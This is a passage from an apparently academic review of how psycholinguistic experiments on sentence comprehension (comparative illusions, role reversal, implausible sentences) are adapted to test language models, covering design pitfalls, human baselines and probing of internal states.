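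In five of the six constructions, participants answered "get it, incorrect" more often than "get it, correct", which suggests that most noticed the fault and repaired it. The exception was "No test is too difficult to fail", which more than three-quarters of responses accepted as correct. This is a problem for theorists who attribute that illusion to inference. The inferential explanation has more support for the comparison about engineers, where *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* uses it to explain differences between sentences. The instructions probably also encouraged inference by warning participants that people often make mistakes.

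Skimming was the fastest process on average and the most variable. One group also did a logic task. Participants who did it before reading the sentences gave fewer "get it, incorrect" answers and more of the other two kinds. Paape suggests they were tired and avoided the effort of inference.

Paape also looked for differences between people. Those who skimmed the candle sentences more than average tended to make fewer inferences in those sentences and in some other constructions. A questionnaire measured charity (assuming that what people say usually makes sense) and pedantry (disliking bad grammar and paying close attention). Charitable readers were more likely to accept the candle sentences as correct. Pedantic readers more often answered "don't get it" to sentences with a missing verb or a verb that did not agree with its subject. People who reasoned well in the logic task distinguished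 more sharply between faulty and correct sentences in several constructions. These results are tentative, because he tested many relationships and the model predicted held-out answers about as well without the questionnaire and logic scores.

Finally, Paape compared the race model with a noisy-channel model in which readers can misremember a sentence without noticing, then repair any error they detect. The noisy-channel model explains "get it, correct" answers without assuming that readers skim, because a reader who has misremembered the sentence finds nothing wrong with it. The race model predicted the data much better overall, but the noisy-channel model did better on slow "get it, incorrect" answers and on quick rejections of faulty sentences.

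This is good evidence that missing an error and repairing it are different events, but it does not settle whether they come from different processes. In Li and Futrell's account, a reader who stops early misses the error, while one who continues finds a discrepancy, so skimming would also be faster than inference. Paape's noisy-channel model did not test this theory, because it did not include depth and, as he notes, ignored how large a correction each sentence needed. However, in Li and Futrell's formula the reader moves from the plausible interpretation towards the literal one, whereas most of Paape's participants seem to have noticed the error and kept the plausible meaning. Li and Ettinger's model allows for such a reader because it retains both interpretations, but it does not predict which one the reader will finally adopt.

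## How a human experiment is turned into a test of a language model

The accounts set out so far agree about most sentences. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to find sentences for which they predict different answers, and then make sure that nothing else about those sentences could explain the results. Ferreira's passives are a convenient starting point. Take one event in the active and the passive, exchange the nouns in each, and ask "Who did the biting?" after all four:

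| Sentence | Noun-verb-noun rule | Plausibility rule | Structured analysis | Noisy-channel inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man. | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| The man bit the dog. | man | dog (wrong) | man | mostly man |
| The man was bitten by the dog. | man (wrong) | dog | dog | dog |
| The dog was bitten by the man. | dog (wrong) | dog (wrong) | man | mostly man |
| **Accuracy** | 50% | 50% | 100% | somewhat under 100% |

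"Wrong" here means at odds with the literal meaning.

Overall accuracy cannot separate these accounts. Both rules score 50%, and so does a system that tosses a coin. Real readers and models may also mix strategies. Imagine three systems that analyse the grammar on half of all trials and do something cruder on the rest. All three average 75%, but their errors fall on different sentences:

| What the system does on the other half | Plausible active | Implausible active | Plausible passive | Implausible passive |
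|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the noun-verb-noun rule | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Uses plausibility | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Guesses | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Comparing actives with passives, and plausible sentences with implausible ones, is enough to tell these systems apart. A further comparison, the interaction, measures whether implausibility does more harm in passives than in actives:

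interaction = (plausible passive − implausible passive) − (plausible active − implausible active)

The interaction is zero for all three systems, and for any other system that picks among these strategies at random. In Ferreira's experiments it was about 14 points, because implausibility lowered her listeners' scores by 14 points when the patient came first and had no effect when the agent did. So the listeners were not just switching between two rules. The pattern fits Chantavarin's proposal that people settle on one reading and reconsider it only if it seems odd. A listener who misinterprets "The man was bitten by the dog" concludes that the man bit the dog, which is odd enough that they may reconsider. If they misinterpret "The dog was bitten by the man", they conclude that the dog bit the man, which seems ordinary and gives them no reason to correct the mistake.

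Structured analysis and noisy-channel inference are harder to distinguish, since both predict mostly literal answers. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to vary the surrounding text, as Gibson and colleagues did. If many of the neighbouring sentences contain errors, a noisy-channel reader should name the dog as the biter more often after "The man bit the dog", and a reader who relies on grammar alone should not. Sentences that need only one correction, such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter", are more sensitive to this change. Researchers who give a model each sentence in a separate conversation cannot see this effect, because there is no surrounding text to vary.

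### A checklist for the design

| Decision | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Use the same words in every version | A rare or long word makes one version harder, whatever its grammar |
| Write many sets of sentences | One verb or pair of nouns produces the whole effect |
| Make each answer correct equally often and vary the order of the options | A habit of saying "yes", or of naming the first option, passes for understanding |
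| Write new sentences | The model has met the published ones |
| Decide which other sentences share the prompt | Earlier items change the answers to later ones |
| Give people the same task, instructions and access to the text | A difference in procedure passes for a difference in ability |
| Compare gaps between conditions | General difficulty passes for reliance on plausibility |

The four biting sentences all use "dog", "man" and a form of "bite". Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, matched their sentences less closely. Their test, CenterBench, nests clauses up to six deep and compares plausible sentences, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", with implausible ones, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". The grammar is the same but the words are not, and some implausible sentences contain verbs as rare as "echolocated".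 Madhusudan and colleagues argue that plausibility cannot be separated from how often words occur together. That is a reasonable defence for combinations of words but not for rare single words, so vocabulary may account for part of the gap they found between plausible and implausible sentences.

Length matters as soon as researchers use probabilities. An extra word can never raise the probability of a string, so the seven-word passive will usually be less probable than the five-word active, even for a model that understands both. Comparing one passive with the other avoids this. (Punctuation needs the same care in garden-path sentences, where a comma can remove the ambiguity.) If researchers cannot match length and word frequency, they can correct for them with a score such as this:

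score = average over words of [ log P(word | preceding words) − log P(word) ]

The second term is the word's overall frequency, so the score measures how much the context helps predict the word. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* found that averaging over length separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences somewhat better, but still poorly. It is safer to match the sentences for length and word frequency than to correct the scores afterwards.

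Averages also depend on tokenisation, the way a model divides text into pieces. Suppose a model splits "postman" into "post" (8 bits) and "man" (1 bit). The word's surprisal is 9 bits, but the average per token is 4.5, so "postman" looks half as surprising as a single-token word with 9 bits. Wilcox and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the surprisal of all the tokens in the part of the sentence under test.

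Human experiments usually include fillers, unrelated sentences that keep participants from noticing what the experiment is about. A model that is given each item in a separate conversation doesn't need them, because there are no earlier items to reveal a pattern. If all the items share a prompt, fillers matter as much as they do for people, because a run of absurd sentences can change the model's predictions about later ones.

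### A fair human baseline

People's accuracy depends heavily on the procedure. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) retested puzzles on which models had reportedly done worse than people. One begins "Cleo kissed Alice and Alice was kissed by Mary" and ends by asking whether Mary was kissed. Half of the 120 participants could see the statement while they answered, and 85.2% of their answers were correct. The other half could not go back to it, and 73.0% of their answers were correct. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 81%, so it did worse than the people who could reread the statement and better than those who could not.

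Goldberg and colleagues prefer the version without rereading because it is closer to ordinary comprehension. But a language model still has every word of the statement available when it answers, so a test of ability is fairer if people can see the text too. The version without rereading is more useful for measuring what people retain from a single reading.

Instructions can also distort the comparison. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment in which people outperformed models on verb agreement in nested clauses. The people had received training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models matched or outperformed the people.

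A human baseline can also be too small. Madhusudan and colleagues tested 24 volunteers, assigning three to each of eight sentences and asking each person six questions. Accuracy on the plausible sentences was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% with one, two, three and four levels of nesting. They conclude that people's performance varies unpredictably with complexity, but each percentage comes from 18 answers about a single sentence, so the unevenness may be due to the choice of sentences.

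Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, ran every item 1,000 times on ChatGPT and on Vicuna, a smaller open model. This gives a precise estimate of how each model answers those items, much as 1,000 sessions with one volunteer would. More runs can't show that the result holds for other sentences or for models in general. That requires testing more items and more models.

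Even with a good baseline, a single gap between plausible and implausible sentences is hard to interpret, because absurd sentences may be harder for several reasons. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, by Emura and Sugawara, measures this gap twice for each item, once when the model only has to read and once when it also has to do arithmetic, and subtracts the first gap from the second. This cancels out whatever makes the item hard in both tasks. They also exclude constructions on which a model scores below 80% without the arithmetic, since errors there may only mean that the model cannot handle the construction. Similar screening left 14 of their 33 human participants, so the human baseline describes people who can cope with a demanding task. If a model gets everything right in both tasks, the method cannot show whether it relies on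 plausibility.

### Sentences the model has met before

"Man bites dog" is a journalists' proverb, so that event appears many times in a model's training text. The classic garden-path sentences appear in textbooks with explanations of how to read them. A model may therefore answer correctly because it has memorized the text, and a low surprisal may only reflect that the sentence is well known.

Researchers can write new items, such as sentences in which a wasp stings a plumber or a plumber stings a wasp. Hu and Levy tested word prediction on 384 sentences that had been public since 2018 and on 222 openings of news articles from one week in March 2023, after their models' training data ended. Cai and colleagues kept the published items but repeated each analysis without the items printed in the original papers. In one test, they dropped "maluma" and "takete", the best-known made-up words for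 round and spiky shapes, and the result did not change.

A model that has read many discussions of garden-path sentences could recognise the type even in a newly written example. A more direct check for memorisation is to search the training data, but companies seldom release it. OLMo's training data is public, which is why *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) includes that model. If a search finds neither the test sentence nor close variants of it, memorisation becomes a much less likely explanation for the result.

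### Asking the model or measuring its probabilities

Researchers can test which noun a model treats as the biter by adding "The one who did the biting was the" after a sentence and comparing the probabilities of "dog" and "man" as the next word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "dog" is 32 times as probable as "man" after "The dog bit the man", and twice as probable after "The man bit the dog". Reversing the nouns weakens the preference for "dog" sixteenfold, or by 4 bits, so the model does use word order. But it still gives "dog", the wrong answer, a higher probability after the second sentence, so a test that recorded only the more probable answer would make the model appear to ignore word order.

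Hu and Levy's experiments explain why the two methods can disagree. Researchers can give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and read off the probabilities of "is" and "are", or they can quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways. Hu and Levy compared reading probabilities directly with three styles of question in six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The tasks were to predict a word, choose the more plausible of two words, judge a sentence, and choose the better of two sentences.

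Measuring the model's probabilities directly usually gave better results than asking it questions, and the two kinds of measurement agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. Models that could do the task at all did better when the question showed them both sentences of a minimal pair than when they had to judge one alone. Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities as the model's competence (what it has learned) and its answers as its performance (what it does with that knowledge on a particular occasion).

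For newer models, probabilities are not always a better guide than answers to questions, as Pasternak's results on emphasis show. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* uses only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, because that training can shift surprisal in ways that complicate comparisons with people. Chatbots have had this training, so a researcher who compares a base model's surprisal with its chatbot version's answers is comparing different networks as well as different methods.

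### Unstable answers and a bias towards "yes"

A system that says yes to everything gets every question right whose answer is yes. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, found a tendency of this kind in three OpenAI models. They asked whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct, ten times per sentence, and half of the sentences were ungrammatical. The last two columns below follow from their overall figures:

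| Model (date tested) | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (November 2022) | 59.0% | 60.0% | about 70% | about 50% |
| text-davinci-003 (January 2023) | 55.6% | 89.1% | about 95% | about 83% |
| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 57.0% | 75.0% | about 82% | about 68% |

Text-davinci-003 looks excellent on grammatical sentences, but it is worse than the other two models at distinguishing them from ungrammatical ones. The difference between the last two columns measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of sentence, and their average measures its bias. A test with only grammatical sentences could not have separated this ability from bias.

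Dentella and colleagues also measured stability in two ways, by counting how often a model gave its less frequent answer and how often it switched between answers. A model that answers yes five times and then no five times switches once, while one that alternates switches nine times, though the totals are the same. On average, the models gave their less frequent answer 1.84 times in ten. Dentella and colleagues argue that a model that had learned a rule would apply it every time, since it does not get tired or distracted. However, chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 80% will say no about one time in five, however well it processed the sentence. Goldberg and colleagues point out that stability depends on temperature, the setting that controls this randomness. At a temperature of zero, answers hardly vary. A model that says yes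 to everything is also perfectly stable, even if it has not learned the rule.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. In these comparisons the models were right almost every time, except on nested clauses, where people were below chance too (47.1%). Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this applies different standards to people and models, because the people had judged sentences one at a time. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the pairs as useful because the strength of a model's preference within a pair can reveal graded knowledge that lines up with human judgements.

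The human participants had pressed C for correct or N for not correct, whereas the models had written free answers. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the exact instructions that people saw, the bias towards yes disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants, but text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 still scored near chance. The response format therefore explains much of the bias but not the poor accuracy.

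The simplest control for questions about who did what is to ask both "Did the dog bite the man?" and "Did the man bite the dog?" after every sentence, and to count the sentence as understood only if both answers are right. A system that always says yes then scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. Asking "Who did the biting?" avoids yes-or-no answers, but a system could still follow another simple rule, such as naming the last noun in the sentence.

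Researchers also have to score open answers. Goldberg and colleagues reviewed the earlier scoring of the kissing puzzles and judged it wrong or ungenerous for 25% of the models' open answers. For example, the expected answer to the puzzle about Mary was no, but they point out that people usually return a kiss, so a well-argued yes can be reasonable.

### When the model reasons before it answers

More time can now help a language model, as it helps a person who looks again at a difficult sentence. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step gives the network more computation. Millière and Rathkopf therefore warn against inferring that a model lacks an ability when it has failed with little room to reason. The linguist Roni Katzir's 2023 argument that a model's errors directly reflect its competence relied on the assumption that more time would not help it.

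CenterBench shows how much this can change the result of a test. Madhusudan and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, with and without reasoning. These are its scores on the most deeply nested sentences:

| Questions | Without reasoning: plausible / implausible | With reasoning: plausible / implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Who did what | 80.9% / 43.0% | 94.6% / 91.9% |
| Counting the participants, and following a link between them | 55.7% / 57.4% | 84.1% / 71.0% |
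| Causes and consequences | 18.0% / 15.6% | 58.8% / 60.8% |

On questions about who did what, reasoning shrank Claude's plausibility gap from 38 points to 3. An experimenter who saw only the answers given without reasoning would conclude that Claude relies heavily on plausibility, when it barely does so after reasoning. On the counting and linking questions, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy but opened a 13-point gap. Reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's models more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, so its effect on the plausibility gap differs between models.

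Reasoning also changes what the experiment measures. A model that lists the nouns and verbs and then pairs them up is working like a linguistics student with pencil and paper, which makes it a poor comparison for someone reading at normal speed. The o1 model that Goldberg and colleagues tested solved all the kissing puzzles, but that score too is more fairly compared with the scores of people who can reread the text. Researchers should turn reasoning off where they can if they want a model's first interpretation, and leave it on if they want to know what the model can work out.

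A model's written steps are a good source of hypotheses about how it reached its answer. In one CenterBench trace, Gemini chose the verb that made the most sense instead of the one the grammar required. In another, it declined to name the person who read a mailman his rights, although the sentence identified that person as a teacher. But as Hu and Levy note, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models' written reasoning can misrepresent what determined the answer. If plausibility is the reason given in a trace, the experimenter still has to check that changing the plausibility changes the answer.

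### What a match with people can establish

If a model shows the human pattern on the four biting sentences, researchers can reject any account of the model that predicts a different pattern. But they cannot infer that the model arrives at its answers the way people do. For example, faulty memory may explain some of the errors Ferreira's listeners made, but it is unlikely to cause the same errors in a model.

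Researchers can also train a model to match human data. Yoshida and colleagues trained language models further on garden-path sentences until the models' surprisal predicted human slowdowns, and it also predicted slowdowns on sentences left out of the training. This shows that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training leads to one.

A language model can pass a test that checks only the direction of an effect while getting its size wrong. For example, Wilcox reports in *Going Beyond "Humanlike"* that people spent about 100 milliseconds longer on a verb that did not agree with its subject, while a model's surprisal predicted a slowdown of only about 12 milliseconds.

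A mismatch with human results also doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability in question. Millière and Rathkopf compare a network that has memorised a long list of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition unlike the one people use. The second network can still add. By the same reasoning, a model that works out who bit whom by a method people don't use still understands the sentence, provided that the method also works on new verbs and constructions.

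To find out which method the model uses, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity and change it. Suppose one pattern of activity seems to mark a noun as the agent, and they swap that pattern between "dog" and "man". If the model uses the pattern to answer "Who did the biting?", the swap should reverse its answer after all four sentences. If the answers stay the same, the model must be relying on something else.

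## Role reversal: do models use word order to decide who did what?

Swapping two nouns is the most direct way to separate word association from structure. "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had" and "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had" contain exactly the same words, but "served" fits only the first. A model that ignores word order must give "served" the same probability in both, while a model that uses word order to identify who did what should give it a much lower probability in the second, where "tipped" would make more sense.

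People given time to complete these sentences respect the roles, although their N400 to "served" is equally small in both.

### BERT and the ROLE-88 sentences

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) turned sentences from Chow and colleagues' experiment into a test for language models by replacing the final verb with a blank. The model's task then resembled the one people do when they complete a sentence. BERT needed no further training for this because it had learned by filling in blanks in ordinary text. Ettinger put a full stop after the blank to encourage BERT to predict a single word instead of the start of a phrase. She kept 88 of the 120 available sentences, dropping pairs in which the best verb was not a single item in BERT's vocabulary. The resulting set, ROLE-88, has 44 pairs.

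She scored BERT on accuracy and sensitivity. Accuracy is how often the verb that people supplied most was BERT's first choice, or one of its first five. Sensitivity is how often BERT gave a verb a higher probability in the word order that the verb fits than in the reversed order, so guessing would score 50%. People's own completions depended strongly on word order. On average, the share of people who supplied a given verb was 23 percentage points higher when it fitted the roles.

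| Measure | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| People's top verb is the model's first choice | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| People's top verb is among the model's first five | 27.3% | 37.5% |
| Verb is more probable in the order it fits | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Verb is more probable by over 0.01 | 31.8% | 43.2% |

These results come from models with 110 million and 340 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, but they still rule out pure word association for BERT. However, BERT's sensitivity to word order did not always lead it to predict a sensible verb. Both versions ranked "served" first in both waitress sentences, although BERT-large gave it a probability 0.6 lower after "which waitress the customer had". Ettinger concluded that BERT could distinguish the two word orders, and that its weakness lay in its knowledge of events or of what the roles imply.

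The last row of the table may understate BERT's sensitivity. Suppose a verb has a probability of 0.008 in the right order and 0.0001 in the wrong one. It is 80 times as probable in the right order, a difference of more than 6 bits, but the pair still fails because the probabilities differ by less than 0.01. This will happen often when many verbs could complete the sentence.

Ettinger also replaced the nouns with "one" and "other", as in "which one the waitress had". Replacing either noun cut BERT-large's top-five accuracy from 37.5% to about 20%. BERT-base's accuracy fell only from 27.3% to 26.1% or 22.7%, depending on the noun. BERT-base therefore seems to have relied mainly on one noun or the other, while BERT-large made more use of the two together.

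The 88 sentences in ROLE-88 are too few to rank models reliably. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, estimated that a comparison of the two best models on ROLE-88 had only a 26% chance of detecting a real difference. They used GPT-3 to produce a larger set, ROLE-1500, and manually filtered out about two-thirds of its output. Most of the 22 models they tested did worse on the new sentences. The top-five accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, fell from 55.7% to 26.1%.

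That drop is weak evidence that models misunderstand roles. When annotators gave one completion for each of 100 of the new sentences, they matched the expected verb only 10% of the time and seldom agreed with one another. Many verbs make sense in these sentences, so a completion scored as wrong may still be sensible. Shivagunde and colleagues also could not calculate sensitivity, because in some pairs the expected verb was the same in both orders.

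### Swapping the nouns or changing the words

A model may do badly on reversed roles because it cannot use word order, or because it is poor at predicting verbs from their participants in general. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) separates these possibilities by testing GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa on three kinds of minimal pair. (An argument role is the part a participant plays in an event.) The first kind swaps the nouns, the second replaces one of the participants, as Chow and colleagues did with the neighbour and the exterminator, and the third changes the verb. Changing "served" to "tipped" in the first waitress sentence would be an example of the third kind.

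| What changes | Effect on people's N400 | Effect on the models' surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the nouns | None | Smallest, and absent in GPT-2 small |
| One of the participants | Larger N400 | Larger |
| The verb | None | Largest by far |

GPT-2 small responded when a participant changed, so it had learned which people and verbs go together, but it failed specifically on word order. A shallow heuristic based on plausibility predicts this pattern, because it favors a verb that suits a waitress and a customer regardless of who is serving whom.

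The large response to a changed verb is harder to interpret. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* attributes it to models relying on cues from particular words, whereas people use a more abstract representation of roles. But the two verbs may also differ in how common they are, which could contribute to the response. The large response means only that the model's behavior differs from the N400, not that its comprehension is defective.

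### Which human response should a model match?

Ettinger chose her sentences because people's early brain responses to them (the N400) differ from their deliberate completions, so a model cannot match both. GPT-2 small's results resemble the N400 when the nouns are swapped. BERT-large's are closer to the completions, since it usually gave the verb a higher probability when the nouns were in the right order. Calling either model "human-like" is therefore informative only if the measure is named.

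Even if GPT-2 small matches the N400 in being insensitive to role reversal, the cause may be different. People may miss the reversal because they have not yet had time to use the roles. GPT-2 small performs the same sequence of computations at the verb however difficult the sentence is, so its insensitivity must come from what it learned or from the limits of the network, not from a lack of time.

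Training alone can produce this failure, because it does little to teach a network that word order can override the usual roles if the training sentences include no such cases. The Sentence Gestalt model, the small network that confidently interpreted the eggs in "the eggs would eat" as being eaten, had never been trained on a sentence in which eggs did the eating. Bhandari and colleagues think this is the likely reason for its confidence.

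Noisy-channel inference could also explain BERT's behaviour. A reader who suspects that the writer swapped the nouns should still expect "served" to some extent after "which waitress the customer had". This is consistent with BERT, which lowers the probability of "served" but keeps it as the first choice. The explanation fits GPT-2 small less well, because a rational reader should treat word order as at least some evidence. ROLE-88 cannot distinguish inference from a weak grammatical analysis, since it presents each sentence alone.

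### Grammatical role inside the network

A model's predictions are only indirect evidence of how it has analysed the nouns. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) examined the internal states of BERT and GPT-2 directly. Both models process text in a series of layers, each revising the output of the one before. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish subjects from objects, using 864 examples of each from ordinary sentences.

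They then separated nouns in their usual role from nouns in an unusual one. "Chef" is a typical subject and "onion" a typical object, so the roles in "The chef chopped the onion" are clear from the words alone. The probes did well on nouns in their usual role from the first layer onwards. For nouns in unusual roles, the early layers mostly reflected the noun's usual role, and the probes became accurate only in later layers. An average over all sentences would have hidden this difference, because most nouns in ordinary text are in their usual role.

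A stricter test swapped the subject and object to make sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". The original and swapped versions contain the same words, so only word order shows which noun has which role. In the higher layers, the probes classified both versions with high accuracy. Papadimitriou and colleagues also checked whether a noun's approximate position in the sentence was enough to identify its role. They scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, then trained and tested probes on the scrambled sentences. On nouns in unusual roles, these probes did little better than chance.

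This is good evidence that word order can override word meaning in a network's internal states. The result also resembles the human pattern, in which the nouns matter early and the roles later, but the experiment doesn't connect a network's layers to the timing of brain responses. The probes identified subjects, not agents, so a network that simply treated the noun before the verb as the one acting could produce the same result.

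Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) included passives in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* They compared "The lawyer saved the author" with "The author was saved by the lawyer", which describes the same event, and with "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses it. People rated the passive as more similar to the original than the reversed sentence. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the internal state for the original was closer to the state for the reversed sentence than to the state for the passive. The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters.

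The overall state thus reflected grammatical form more than who did what, but that information was still present. In a harder test with 12 constructions, Denning and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same agent. Classifiers using the ordinary internal states mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. One using a single attention head in BERT, a component that controls how much each word draws on the others, reached 79%. Similarity between states mainly reflects their most prominent information, and a model may still retrieve less prominent information to answer a question.

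Even very small networks contain some information about who did what. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained models to predict text from Wikipedia. The models had 0.4 million to 57 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual words. They tested how well the models' internal states could supply answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" Answers overlapped with the correct ones by 36% to 45%, compared with 24% to 26% for untrained networks. Further training on the questions raised the overlap to 45% to 66%. But the questions were about ordinary sentences, so some of the improvement may come from word meaning.

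### Newer and larger models

The influence of word association seems to weaken as models grow. *CxMP* (2026), a set of minimal pairs about grammatical constructions, includes sentences with the participants switched, such as "The student taught the teacher English". Scores differed widely between versions of the same construction in mid-sized models, but less in larger ones.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested three more recent models on 2,400 sentences, including actives, passives and clefts. They varied separately whether a noun was the agent and whether it came first. After each sentence they asked a question such as "Who treated someone?" and compared the probabilities of the two nouns as the answer. One of their examples shows how word order and plausibility both affect the result:

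| Sentence | Probability of "doctor" | Probability of "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 99.4% | 0.02% |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 99.5% | 0.02% |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | 8.5% | 90.9% |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | 26.7% | 72.6% |

The model gave the correct answer a higher probability every time, which it could not have done by following only the noun-verb-noun rule or only a plausibility rule. It must have combined word order with the passive form, as a structured analysis does. But it was much less certain when the lawyer did the treating, and least certain when that sentence was passive, the condition in which Ferreira's listeners also made the most errors. A single example cannot establish that pattern, but it shows how plausibility can influence a model even when its answer is correct.

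Across all the sentences, Qwen3.6-27B was right 79% of the time, Gemma-3-12B 88% and Gemma-3-27B-IT 99%. Gemma-3-27B-IT is the only one of the three trained to follow instructions, so its advantage may not come from size.

Probes could read the roles from all three models with at least 97.5% accuracy when trained on the same pair of nouns, such as "doctor" and "nurse". On a new pair, accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% at the noun itself. At the end of the sentence it fell below chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to their test setup. The models may therefore represent roles partly in a form specific to the nouns. However, the main set had only three noun pairs, so a probe had just two from which to learn a more general pattern.

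An invented verb tests more directly whether a model's knowledge of roles extends beyond familiar words. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, used only active sentences to teach human participants and models which nouns could be the subject and object of "blorked", then tested them on passives. In one experiment, white things blorked red things, a pattern that matches no known English verb. Human participants did about equally well on actives and passives. The models, which included Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 2.8B, did worse on passives. They succeeded only when the nouns suggested a familiar meaning, as when people blorked drinks.

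This is evidence against these models having a fully abstract grammar of roles, although all of them are small. People and models were also trained differently. People received feedback on 12 active sentences, while Wilson and Frank adjusted the models' weights on many versions of such sentences. That may have taught a model that white things come first, rather than teaching it what the verb allows.

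When a sentence only names two people, plausibility can't help a model decide who did what, since Alice is as likely to love Bob as Bob is to love Alice. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave Qwen, Gemma and Llama models lists of facts like "Alice loves Bob" and examined their internal states after a question. The states depended mainly on which fact the question concerned and whether it asked who loves or who is loved, not on the person named. These two properties accounted for 65% to 82% of the variation between questions. Zhou could also make a model answer from a different fact by altering its state, but this did not change who had which role.

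Dawlah and colleagues tried to alter the roles by shifting each model's internal state in a direction meant to make a noun more like an agent. In two of the models, this made the noun a more likely answer, but it had no more effect than control edits on how far the model distinguished the noun's two roles. A separate check of the editing method failed in all three models, so the direction may play no part in assigning roles, or the edits may have been too weak.

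## Implausible and ambiguous sentences: how much does plausibility decide?

Plausibility made one model less certain who did the treating in "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", but it did not change the answer. More absurd sentences can change it. People often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. Cai and colleagues tried such sentences on the December 2022 version of ChatGPT and on Vicuna, which has 13 billion parameters, with questions like "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" This is how often each model's answer contradicted the literal meaning:

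| Sentence | Likely error | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother gave the candle the daughter. | "to" dropped | 92% | 54% |
| The mother gave the daughter to the candle. | "to" added | 56% | 47% |
| Plausible versions of both | none | 3% | 37% |

Like people, ChatGPT corrected the first sentence more often than the second, but it corrected both kinds more than people usually do. Gibson's participants corrected about 54% of sentences with a dropped word and 34% of those with an added one, averaged over several constructions. A bias towards "yes" may explain part of the excess, because answering "yes" to the example question counts as a correction for both absurd sentences. But neither this bias nor a rule that picks the most plausible event can explain the 36-point difference between the two sentences, since the "yes" answer and the most plausible event are the same for both.

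Noisy-channel inference predicts the difference, but a model would also show it if it understood the construction without "to" less well. "To" marks the recipient explicitly, so a model may follow the grammar more reliably when the word is there. Vicuna misread more than a third of the plausible sentences, and its difference was not statistically significant, so its results are weak evidence about how it treats errors.

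### Longer sentences

Asami and Sugawara built a much larger test, GELP (short for "good-enough language processing"), with 7,680 items. They swapped the person and the thing in plausible sentences from eight constructions, turning "The boy kicked the ball" into "The ball kicked the boy". They also varied memory load by adding one or two unrelated clauses, as in "The girl bought the cup and the ball kicked the boy". The 304 English-speaking participants could not look back at the sentence when the yes-or-no question appeared. Three people answered each item, and the majority answer counted.

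Asami and Sugawara expected implausible sentences to cause more errors, but people got 87.9% of the plausible items right and 85.4% of the implausible ones. Their average was 86.6%. Memory load and the correct answer mattered far more:

| Clauses in the sentence | All questions | Questions whose correct answer was no |
|---|---|---|
| One | 92.8% | 86.9% |
| Two | 86.2% | 75.4% |
| Three | 80.9% | 67.3% |

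When the correct answer was yes, accuracy averaged 96.7% and stayed above 94% in every condition. After reading that the ball kicked the boy, people almost always agreed that it had, whereas someone who had mentally corrected the sentence would have said no. Asami and Sugawara conclude that people under load remembered the words without analysing in detail who did what, and tended to say yes when the question repeated those words.

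Two features of the design may have hidden an effect of plausibility. First, half of the items were implausible, and Gibson's participants corrected fewer sentences when implausible ones were common. Second, the majority vote removes occasional mistakes. If each reader has an independent one-in-five chance of misinterpreting a sentence, the majority will be wrong about one time in ten.

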